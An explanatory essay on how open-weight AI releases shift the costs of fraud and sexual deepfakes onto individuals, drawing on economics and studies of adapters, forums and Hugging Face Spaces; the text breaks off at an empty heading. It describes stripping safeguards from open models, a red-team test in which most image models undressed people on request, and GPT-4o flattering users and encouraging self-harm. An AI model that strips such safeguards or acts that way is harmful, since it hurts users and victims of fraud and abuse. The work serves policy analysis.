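# How open release of generative AI changes who pays for its misuse

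## Open-weight release and the people who can end up paying for misuse

Open-weight release means publishing a trained AI model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a picture or a spoken sentence. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can alter the model and run it without asking its developer. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, is a prominent example. Others include the Wan video models from the Chinese company Alibaba and OpenAI's gpt-oss language models.

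Most people who download open-weight models do nothing harmful with them, but some use them for fraud, impersonation, or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. A bank that faces more convincing fraud can hire analysts, buy detection software and write off its losses. A pensioner who hears a clone of her grandson's voice asking for money, or a student whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her, has much less to fall back on. The worry is that open release shifts the harm of misuse from institutions like the bank to people like these.

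### Open models, closed models and adapters

A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code are all free to download and use without restriction. Much of what people call "open source" AI is not fully open, because its developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open once its weights are released, because the developer then gives up exclusive control over what happens next. The model still counts as open if its licence forbids certain uses, as some licences may.

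Control over the weights matters because it allows fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples. Updating every weight in a large model takes expensive hardware, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that expense. For example, one layer's weights might form a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. Their product has the same shape as W, and the altered layer computes with W + BA. The result is an adapter, a small file that people can share separately and load on top of the base model.

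Training an adapter to reproduce a particular person's face can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). Anyone who downloads the finished adapter needs neither the photographs nor the skill to train it.

Copying a voice takes even less than copying a face. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight speech model that copies a voice from three seconds of audio, with no fine-tuning. A speaker encoder turns the clip into a numerical description of the voice, which the model uses to speak any text in that voice. The smaller version produces its first sound in 97 milliseconds. Cloned voices are harder for researchers to count because they leave behind no file like a face adapter, which often carries its target's name and sits on a public site.

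### Who loses control when the weights are public

Kapoor and colleagues attribute five distinctive properties to open models. Each has good and bad uses and takes a means of control away from somebody.

With broader access, the developer no longer chooses its users. A closed provider can check customers' identities and close the accounts of those who abuse the service. Limits on who may download a model are much weaker. Meta offered its first LLaMA language model only to approved applicants in early 2023, but by March copies were circulating in public.

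When users can customise a model more freely, they can also remove its developer's safeguards. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that Stability AI shipped Stable Diffusion with a filter for sexual content that users could switch off by changing one line of code. Refusals trained into the weights last longer than a detachable filter, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious.

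The third property is local use. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, but a forger can also run it without the hidden watermark or origin data that a closed provider can attach to every output. The resulting loss spreads well beyond the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists platforms, fact-checkers and ordinary recipients among those who then find it harder to tell synthetic material from real. The framework carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, develops open-weight models itself.

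Developers can withdraw a closed model, but they can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot withdraw and which people download more than three million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. Hosting platforms keep some control, because delisting a model stops many casual users, but delisting does little about copies already saved. If a woman finds an adapter online that generates images of her face and gets it taken down, an unknown number of other copies remain.

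Lastly, nobody monitors use centrally. When a model runs on a private computer, the developer can't see how it is used and has no logs to give investigators, who could request them from a closed provider. Kapoor and colleagues allow for a partial exception, since some companies that rent out ready-to-use open models know which models their customers run and could cooperate with developers on moderation.

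These controls make closed models safer only if their owners use them. In late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, a figure that Kamachee and colleagues cite. A single company could have stopped this misuse, which was not true of Stable Diffusion.

### The supply chain

Several other parties usually stand between a developer and a victim. Kamachee and colleagues trace the chain for sexual deepfakes. A developer such as Alibaba or Stability AI trains a model and publishes the weights. A hosting platform, typically Hugging Face or Civitai, stores them and makes them searchable. Modifiers download the model, fine-tune it and upload their own versions, which other people modify again. App makers build paid apps around these versions, and the user uploads a photograph. Social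 networks, forums and messaging services then spread the result. Users with some technical skill skip the app and use models directly from the hosting platform.

Apps bring in people who could never run a model themselves. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports that more than 200 nudification services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image within minutes, build on open-source models. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists a wider set of 11 kinds of technology, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. Some of these have leverage over sites that host models. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people's likenesses after new regulation and pressure from payment processors, but users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and put them on Hugging Face.

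Fraud with a cloned voice reaches its target by telephone, and the money leaves through a bank or another payment company. Unlike the subject of a sexual deepfake, a defrauded person can therefore turn to an institution with money and legal duties of its own.

Responsibility is unsettled further up the chain. Kapoor and colleagues find no established norm for dividing safety work between an open model's developer and its users, and Casper and colleagues add that repeated modification across several countries makes it harder to say who should answer for a harm. Contracts help little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that permissive licences grant such broad rights that they leave almost no room to restrict later use. Criminal law does not always settle the question either. Ding and colleagues found that several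 American states punish the creation of fake intimate images without saying clearly who in the chain counts as the creator. When no one upstream is clearly responsible, whoever first suffers a loss tends to bear it.

### Kinds of cost and cost bearers

Fraud costs more than the money fraudsters take. Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, estimate that fraud cost England and Wales £14.4 billion in the year to March 2024, including £9.2 billion from fraud against individuals. They count spending to prevent fraud, the damage it causes, and the response afterwards. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) gives the same estimates per incident. The table groups some of that report's categories, and small gaps in the totals are due to rounding.

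| Kind of cost | Fraud against an individual | Fraud against a business | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and insurance administration | £270 | £1,140 | Banks; the business |
| Money lost | £1,010 | £490 | The target |
| Emotional harm | £610 | No estimate | The target |
| Lost work | £360 | £280 | The target; employers |
| Health care | £280 | No estimate | The public |
| Police and courts | £140 | £50 | The public |
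| Response by banks and the business itself | £220 | £220 | Banks; the business |
| Total | £2,880 | £2,170 | |

Businesses bear about half of their fraud costs before any fraud happens, through spending on defence and insurance. For individuals the share is under a tenth, and nearly four-fifths comes afterwards as loss and harm. This is consistent with institutions being defended and individuals not, but the method exaggerates the difference. Cornwell and Watkins assume that individuals buy no protection of their own, and they leave out employees' distress for lack of evidence. The £270 of protection counted for individuals is money that banks spend on their customers' behalf.

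The column for money lost shows how much fraudsters take. It does not show who bears the loss in the end, because Cornwell and Watkins leave refunds out of the total. A refund moves a loss from customer to bank without reducing it. The cost bearer is the person or organisation left with the loss after refunds, insurance and legal claims. This may be the target, a bank that refunds the target, a social platform that pays moderators or damages, a developer that loses a lawsuit, or the public, through police and health services. Bengio and colleagues judge that developers currently carry only some of the potential cost of the risks their models create.

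There is no comparable account for sexual imagery. Ding and colleagues describe psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and women who withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. The Home Office's list of unit costs, which runs from homicide to theft from a vehicle, has no separate line for intimate-image abuse. Any comparison in pounds alone will therefore understate the harm to individuals.

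### Displacement, expansion and legal transfer

The claim that open release shifts costs onto individuals can mean different things. Suppose that fraudsters take £10 million a year directly from banks and £10 million from account holders. If banks improve their defences and the fraudsters turn to easier targets, the figures might become £6 million and £14 million. This is displacement, because harm has moved from one target to another. Suppose instead that cheap voice cloning brings in new fraudsters, and the figures become £10 million and £14 million. This is expansion, because account holders lose the same £14 million as in the first case but the banks' losses have not fallen.

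A survey of victims would record the same rise, from £10 million to £14 million, in both cases. To show displacement, a researcher also needs the institutions' losses over the same period and some evidence that the fall in those losses led to the rise in victims' losses. To show expansion, a researcher needs only to establish that harm to individuals grew and that no fall elsewhere offset it.

Legal transfer shifts a loss after it has occurred. If a new rule makes banks refund half of what their customers lose to fraud, the customers' loss falls from £14 million to £7 million and the banks cover the other £7 million. Customers then lose £3 million less than they did at the start, even though criminals target them more heavily and fraudsters take just as much as they did before the rule. Statutes, refund rates and court awards provide the evidence for a transfer, while crime figures alone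 can mislead in either direction.

The harm from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can hardly have shifted from institutions to individuals, because its victims have always been individuals. It seems to have expanded to more private individuals while still affecting celebrities, who can afford lawyers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that the adapters circulating on the forum 4chan still overwhelmingly depict famous women, but that ordinary people are now targets too.

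### Caused by AI, by open models, or by one release

Each of these claims also has to establish a cause, which depends on what the researcher compares. Researchers who say AI caused a harm are comparing it with what would happen in a world without generative models, where Photoshop forgeries and telephone scams already existed, while those who blame open models are comparing it with what would happen if there were only closed services. The 4chan study traced 42.4 per cent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan. Those shares are good evidence of which tools people used, but not of how many of the images the same people would have made with a closed service or older software. The Grok episode shows that a poorly guarded closed model can take over some of the demand.

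Blaming a particular release is harder still, because the harm has to be compared with what people could already do using the open models in circulation. The harm a release adds beyond that is its marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step analysis for assessing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk can be small for each release but large for all of them together. For example, ten releases that each raise a harm by 3 per cent raise it by about a third in total.

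A single case is seldom enough to show which release was responsible. A recording made locally may have no mark of its origin, and a victim's bank has little reason to ask which software produced the voice. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from aggregate data, such as counts of adapters by base model or changes in misuse after a release, and even this is limited for fraud. Cornwell and Watkins lacked the data to divide their £14.4 billion by type of fraud, let alone by the tools used.

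## Economic reasoning about cheaper attacks and weak defences

Economic reasoning can help where records do not show which software a criminal used. A simple model of a profit-seeking attacker predicts whom he will start to attack when attacks become cheaper and whom he will leave alone when defences improve. The model suits fraud much better than sexual imagery.

### The attacker's rule

A criminal who wants money should attack when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of trying. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the full cost of an attempt, including finding a victim and turning access into cash.

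Some invented figures illustrate the rule. Suppose a fraud against a bank yields £1,000,000 if it succeeds, and 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed, so an attempt brings in £1,000 on average. A fraud against a private person yields £2,000 and succeeds 2 per cent of the time, so an attempt brings in £40 on average.

| Invented case | Cost of an attempt | Average gain from the bank | Average gain from a person | Worth attacking |
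|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap tools | £100 | £1,000 | £40 | The bank only |
| With cheap tools | £10 | £1,000 | £40 | Both |
| After the bank cuts the chance of success to 0.0005% | £10 | £5 | £40 | The person only |

When the cost of an attack drops from £100 to £10, fraudsters start attacking private individuals as well as the bank, which is called expansion. When the bank then improves its defences, fraudsters stop attacking it because only private individuals are still worth attacking.

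That last step also displaces harm onto private people only if the fraudsters can make a limited number of attempts. A gang with unlimited capacity would already be attacking everyone it could profit from, so losing the bank gives it no new victims. But suppose the gang can make only 1,000 attempts a month. While the bank is weak, the gang aims all of them at the bank, because an attempt there earns £990 after costs, compared with £30 for an attempt on a person. Once the bank is strong, the gang aims all 1,000 attempts at private people and takes £2,000 each from about 20 of them. The bank's losses fall by £1 million a month, and private people's losses rise by £40,000. Software that automates the work raises the number of attempts a gang can make, so the model supports expansion more than displacement.

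### Why fraudsters used to leave most people alone

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most internet users escape harm each year, even though many have poor security, because a mass attack has to be profitable on average. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

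Some evidence suggests that attackers respond to costs in this way. Allodi and Massacci reasoned that if writing an attack program takes a large initial investment, mass attackers should be slow to start exploiting new software flaws and should prefer the easy ones. Both predictions held in a large dataset of observed attacks. But those attackers were breaking into computers, and the costs of deceiving people may be different.

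Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as with bulk spam. An attack that takes work on each target is not scalable. His examples include e-mails tailored to their recipient and the "Stuck in London" scam, in which the fraudster poses as a stranded traveller. Herley's earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) concludes that work on individual targets pays only when the expected value is high, so very few people ever experience such attacks.

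A telephone call in a grandson's voice used to need that kind of work. Now that software can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, some of the work has gone, and the fraudster can afford to be less choosy about whom he calls. Herley's treatment of target selection makes it possible to say how much less. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would fall for a scam and yield a profit, and that the fraudster needs one success in every 20 attempts. He must then find some visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else:

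(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

If attempts become ten times cheaper, a fraudster can accept one success in 200, and the ratio he needs falls to 50. If they become a hundred times cheaper, it falls to 5. Herley uses mammograms to show how hard such sorting is. After decades of refinement, they flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it. With attempts a hundred times cheaper, a fraudster who once needed a test far better than a mammogram could use a worse one.

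Cloning the voice is only part of the cost, however. Herley argues that stealing bank passwords is easy but getting the money out is hard, because banks can reverse most transactions. Thieves need "money mules", people who receive a transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form, and each mule can be used only once or twice. Suppose that £30 of the invented £100 goes on making the call convincing and £70 on finding the victim and moving the money. Free voice cloning lowers the cost to £70, so attacking a person worth £40 would still lose money.

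The saving from open models may be even smaller, since many closed services are also cheap. An open model mainly removes the risk that a provider will close the fraudster's account or hand its logs to the police. That risk belongs in C, but it is hard to put a monetary value on.

Fraud against individuals was also growing before any of these tools were common. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by the researchers behind a large cybercrime study, named authorised push payment fraud as a growth area three years before Stable Diffusion was released. In this kind of fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money.

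### Sexual imagery breaks the model

Herley confines his argument to crimes committed for money, and most of it does not apply to someone who wants a fake nude of a particular classmate. If she removes her photographs from the internet, he does not move on to the next-easiest student. Because he does not switch targets, making images cheaper can only add victims or add images of existing ones.

The obstacles that protect most people from fraud are also missing. The offender already knows his victim, so he doesn't have to search a large population for a profitable one, and he doesn't need a money mule because the image is what he was after. Being of no interest to almost everyone else doesn't protect her. He used to be held back mostly by the skill and time that a convincing forgery took, along with shame and the fear of being caught. Adapters and nudification services remove the need for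 skill and cut most of the time required. Easier production should therefore matter more here than in fraud, where finding victims and moving money are as hard as before.

The attacker's rule still applies to people who sell the tools. A nudification service needs customers and a way to take their payments, so it will close or move if its costs exceed its income. The rule also applies to someone who extorts money from strangers by threatening them with fake nudes. If the first victim refuses to pay, the extortionist can switch to another.

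Money is also a poor measure of the harm. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) counts distress as a direct loss in principle but generally leaves it out, because it is hard to measure and victims usually cannot sue for it. The paper also quotes British government figures from 2005 in which an average robbery took £109 and caused £3,048 worth of distress. An estimate that excluded distress would miss most of the harm from sexual imagery.

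### The cost of defence

Anderson and colleagues divide the cost of cybercrime into direct losses to victims, indirect losses such as lower trust in online banking, and the cost of defence. Criminals' earnings can be tiny by comparison. The network of hijacked computers behind a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam.

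Much defence spending is a fixed cost, which favours large organisations. If a fraud-detection system costs £5 million (again an invented figure), a bank with ten million customers pays 50p per customer. A savings club with 10,000 members would pay £500 per member, and no individual could buy such a system alone.

But individuals can benefit from economies of scale when somebody else organises the defence. Anderson and colleagues describe a German call centre for people whose computers had been hijacked, which notified 315,518 of them in its first year. Setting it up and running it for that year cost about €2 million, or a little over €6 per person, and fewer than 1 per cent needed help by telephone. A bank's fraud checks can give its customers similar protection. A person's safety therefore depends less on her own budget than on whether a large organisation is placed to prevent the loss.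 In fraud, one usually is. With sexual imagery, a hosting platform or social network could protect the victim, but it does not hold her money and she may not be its customer.

Large institutions are vulnerable too. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a program with a million flaws. A well-funded defender finds 100,000 in a year and a part-time attacker finds one, yet the defender has only a 10 per cent chance of already knowing about that one. Some defence costs also rise with the number of attacks. According to *Offense at Scale*, the security lab Irregular's analysis of cyber attacks, better models lower the expected cost of a successful break-in, while defenders must investigate every alert, and staff begin to miss things as alerts pile up. Cheap attacks can therefore hurt both banks and their customers.

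### Who has a reason to defend

An organisation that can afford to defend people may still have no reason to. Anderson's best example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so banks grew careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

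The European banks' carelessness created an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose choice causes it. Moore and Anderson (2011) write in *Economics and Internet Security* that security often fails because the organisations that defend systems do not bear the full cost of failure. Anderson takes another example from the economist Hal Varian, who observed that computer users might happily pay $100 to protect their own machines but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals using those machines to attack Amazon. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model benefits from wide adoption, while the losses from misuse fall mostly on people who have never heard of the model.

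Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding work in the economics of law, offers a way to decide who should bear such losses. According to Posner's *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Calabresi thought the main purpose of accident law was to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at least expense.

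Suppose a bank has a million customers and fraudsters take £2,000 a year from each of 1,000 of them, £2 million in all. The bank could halve this with a payment check that costs £300,000. Customers could also halve it by taking precautions, at a cost of £5 each in time and trouble, or £5 million altogether. The bank is the cheapest avoider. But if customers bear the losses, nobody acts, because the bank would save nothing by paying for the check and each customer would spend £5 to reduce her average loss by £1. If the bank bears the losses, it spends £300,000 to save £1 million. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the basic economic case for making banks refund victims of fraud.

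It is less clear whether a model's developer can prevent misuse most cheaply. Before release, the developer may be able to prevent some misuse at low cost, for example by leaving sexual images out of the training data. After release, a hosting platform or payment company may be able to prevent it more cheaply. Putting the loss on one party can also make another less careful. Posner points out that Calabresi credited workers' compensation schemes with greatly reducing accidents but cited no data, and that such schemes may have raised the injury rate by making workers less careful. Bank customers who expect a full refund might likewise take more risks.

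### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Supporters of open release argue that it also helps defenders. A bank can use a public voice model to train a detector, and researchers can study the same weights that a fraudster uses. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace this argument to computer security, where publishing a software flaw often helps defenders. The software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to every user.

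Voice cloning has no such fix, because it exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which no update can replace. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Software might detect the fake, but using it could mean monitoring calls, paying for a lot of computing and interrupting genuine conversations with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to filter their own fakes and keep the ones it misses. In tests of Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it, the articles that remained after a detector had filtered them were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them.

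Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Publishing a model's weights widens this zone to include people who could never have afforded to train the model. Many small-time fraudsters and makers of sexual deepfakes are probably in this zone.

The same reasoning applies to defenders. A company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and would probably have made the discovery anyway, so publication gives it little. A pensioner also gains little, because she could not use the weights. The defenders who gain most are organisations that can adapt a free model but could not train one, such as a small bank, a telephone company or a charity that helps victims remove images. Their gain is real, and it is the strongest support for the objection. But they still have to pay to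 run a detector and deal with its mistakes, while a fraudster needs only one convincing call. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They do not weigh this against the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress.

AI capabilities spread over time even if developers keep their models' weights private. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. They call this the access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance over time. The same progress also lets the biggest spenders build better models, which is the performance effect. Publishing the weights of an advanced model lets everyone else skip the training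 cost at once. On this view, the harm a release causes depends partly on how much sooner it gives criminals a capability, and on whether defenders would have used the extra time.

The performance effect may help defenders, since the richest developers could use their better models to protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues warn that this advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Once a cloned voice can fool a relative on the telephone, a better clone adds little, and criminals with older models have caught up. Defenders can still run more copies of their models, but whether that helps depends on how hard the fake is to detect. The organisations with the most computing power to use for defence are also unlikely to be the ones whose members lose their savings.

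### Quantities that theory cannot supply

Posner criticised Calabresi mainly for condemning the existing law of negligence without studying how it worked in practice. Economic arguments about open models can be criticised on the same grounds, because they do not measure how much of a fraudster's costs the software removes or how many more attempts he could make with it. Even a fall in a bank's losses is ambiguous. Reported card fraud losses in Britain fell after 2008, but Anderson and colleagues suspected that banks had achieved part of the fall by pushing losses onto shops and cardholders, which would be a transfer rather than displacement.

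Technology can also change a great deal without changing the overall pattern of crime. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, repeated their study after seven years in which smartphones replaced PCs and many services moved to the cloud. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because total payments had grown faster. A rise in fraud after an open model is released could likewise reflect growth in payments, so researchers need to compare fraud losses with the total value of payments.

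## Measurements of sexual deepfakes made with open models

Sexual deepfakes leave more public evidence than fraud does, because people upload adapters to hosting platforms, post photographs on forums and ask strangers to digitally undress the people in them, and advertise nudification services in return for free credits. Several research teams have counted these files and posts since 2025. The counts are good evidence about tools and fairly good evidence about targets. The evidence for the most striking finding, that targets have shifted from celebrities to private people, is weaker than it first appears.

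### Adapters on hosting platforms

Hawkins and colleagues collected records of every model that uploaders to Civitai had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022, an average of about 430 each. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA adapters.

Not all of these models are for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of them "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw" ("not safe for work", meaning explicit). Civitai's rules probably explain part of the gap. The rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but in practice they applied to the example images on a model's page and not to what the model could produce. Uploaders therefore had good reason to avoid the word "nude". Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not tell how many of the models people used to make sexual images.

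To find out whom the models depict, they manually reviewed a second set of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux (an open-weight image generator from Black Forest Labs), taken from Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 were made to depict an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Civitai users had downloaded the models of women 1.46 million times and the models of men 24,000 times. In the first, larger set, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted women.

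Hawkins and colleagues did not test the claim that an adapter takes 20 photographs and 15 minutes to make. The number of photographs comes from uploaders' descriptions and a training guide, and the time comes from a YouTube tutorial that assumes a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Some of the most popular models used about 200 photographs. Still, the skill is not rare, since 2,804 people had uploaded at least one celebrity model. Few of them can have done it for money, at least on Civitai itself, where tips for all 34,439 models came to roughly $1,500.

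Searches by tag or name miss models whose uploaders disguise them. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) had to convert obfuscated file names on Civitai to ordinary letters and remove emojis and version numbers before they could look up the person an adapter depicted. Broad searches can include models made for other purposes. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names contained terms associated with sexual deepfakes, but those terms included "realistic" and "girl", and they acknowledge that a single match doesn't clearly indicate a model's purpose.

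Civitai also let users post bounties, which are requests for somebody else to make something. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) counted 321 bounties for deepfakes of real people: 289 of women, 31 of men and one of a non-binary person. Only 24 were openly sexual. As with the tags, it is hard to know whether any of the other 297 sought sexual content without saying so.

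### What people make and ask for on forums

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang downloaded archived threads from a 4chan board where people request sexual pictures, covering the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They collected 80,366 posts and 49,874 media files, and identified 24,105 of the files as AI-generated sexual images and videos.

The researchers sorted the pictures in stages. One classifier discarded those with no sexual content, and a commercial detector, Hive AI, then flagged 13,539 of the rest as AI-generated. Hive tends to miss real photographs in which software has replaced only the clothes, so the researchers trained another classifier on 206 examples and found 2,363 more. They counted all 8,203 videos they could process, because more than 98 per cent of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

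The classifier for undressed photographs made no mistakes in testing, but the test used only 42 images. A more serious weakness is that no stage checked whether the person in a picture exists, so an AI-generated nude of an invented woman would have counted as a picture of a private person. Such images are probably uncommon on a board for requests, but any that were included inflated the figure for private people.

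Requests are stronger evidence, because the person asking usually attaches an ordinary photograph of the target. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests, of which 12,615 (about three-quarters) targeted people their software did not recognise as celebrities. For 23 per cent of requests, a sexual image of the same person appeared in the same thread.

Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied a long-running series of threads on a different 4chan board. They analysed the text of 282,154 comments from 165 days in 2025 and did not view any images. They counted only 62 of 17,702 requests for images as successful, or 0.4 per cent. The regulars there may be less willing to fulfil requests, but much of the difference from Cui and colleagues' result probably comes from the method. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues counted a request as successful only if their software classified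 a reply as sharing something, and the software often missed such replies. Cui and colleagues counted a request as successful if any matching face appeared in the thread.

Fewer comments, 4,975, asked for tools or other resources instead of finished images. Three-quarters of these requests were for things like adapters, models and prompts, which let people make images themselves. Guides linked from each new thread led to 156 adapters depicting 141 famous women and no men. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, almost all the sexual models users linked to were available from a single archive site, and 63 per cent of the models there had disappeared at least once from the platform that first hosted them.

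### Tools that need no skill

In six Reddit forums for sexual AI content, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudification service. Two-thirds of them contained a referral link. Services often reward such links with free credits, so users advertise the services. Only one of the 3,683 contained the word "consent". Earlier research found that many nudification services build on open models, but it is not clear from the posts which models these services use, so the counts are weak evidence about open models in particular.

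Hugging Face makes some open models nearly as easy to use through "Spaces", small web apps that let anyone try a model in a browser without installing it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent of these had code to check their output, and none checked what users asked for. They then took nine models behind highly ranked image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress the person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so in response to a single plain request.

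For a third test, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, in 33 languages, 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7 per cent targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin treat the 73 per cent as a lower bound because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual use. The figure could also be too high, because a person who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, which adds requests without adding people. The researchers deliberately logged no accounts or addresses, so they could not check for repeat requests.

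These models are open, but they run on Hugging Face's website, where the company could intervene. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan wrote that the code review covered nearly 500 Spaces and asked Hugging Face for an explanation. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but maintained that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. It may not need to do either, because an August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing such images, which is a smaller job than reading every prompt.

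### Whether targets have shifted to private people

*From Celebrities to Anyone* reports in its abstract that 55.8 per cent of targets are now non-celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in "prior studies". If that is right, the harm has moved towards people with much less money and help to fight it.

The abstract does not name the earlier studies, but the paper's main comparison is with research on a deepfake marketplace that closed in May 2025. The marketplace allowed only celebrities as targets, so very few private people would appear there even if many deepfakes of classmates and colleagues were circulating elsewhere.

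The two 4chan studies show how much the share of requests for private people can depend on the venue. In the threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, their software labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and 190 as requests for private people, or 3 per cent. On the other board, a few months later, private people made up 75 per cent. Users' tastes can hardly have changed that much over one winter. The first community had formed around celebrity adapters, while on the second board people post a photograph and wait for someone to edit it. The 3 per cent is probably too low, because the software processed only text and could not identify the subject of a photograph captioned "please". But even a large correction would leave a wide gap between the two boards.

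The 55.8 per cent is a share of images and videos, so a person who appears in ten of them counts ten times. To identify celebrities, Cui and colleagues used Google's Gemini model, which was right on 88 of 100 test images. If it made mistakes at the same rate throughout, and all in the same direction, the true share could be anywhere from about 44 to 68 per cent. They instructed Gemini to answer "unknown" unless it was very confident, so it probably classed minor celebrities as private people more often than the reverse. However, their broad definition of a celebrity included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform, and many such people have no lawyer or publicist.

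Even so, some of the shift is probably real. Older tools need a couple of dozen clear photographs, which are easier to find for an actress than for a colleague, but newer tools need only one. A video model such as Wan can animate a single photograph, and private people appeared in 60 per cent of the videos on the board, compared with 53 per cent of the still images. SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion that many celebrity adapters build on, made 36 per cent of the celebrity images that Cui and colleagues could trace and 18 per cent of the others. Counting only adapters therefore misses most private targets, which helps to explain why the repository studies found so few.

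Other evidence supports this. Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6 per cent of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged, though it is unclear how many of the rest involved real people. The online-safety company ActiveFence, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, estimated that the number of threads about making AI sexual images of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023, but threads about celebrities may have grown just as fast.

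The number of private people targeted has very likely grown since 2022, but nobody has measured how much their share of all targets has grown. That would take two measurements of the same board, years apart, with the same classifier.

### Which models people use

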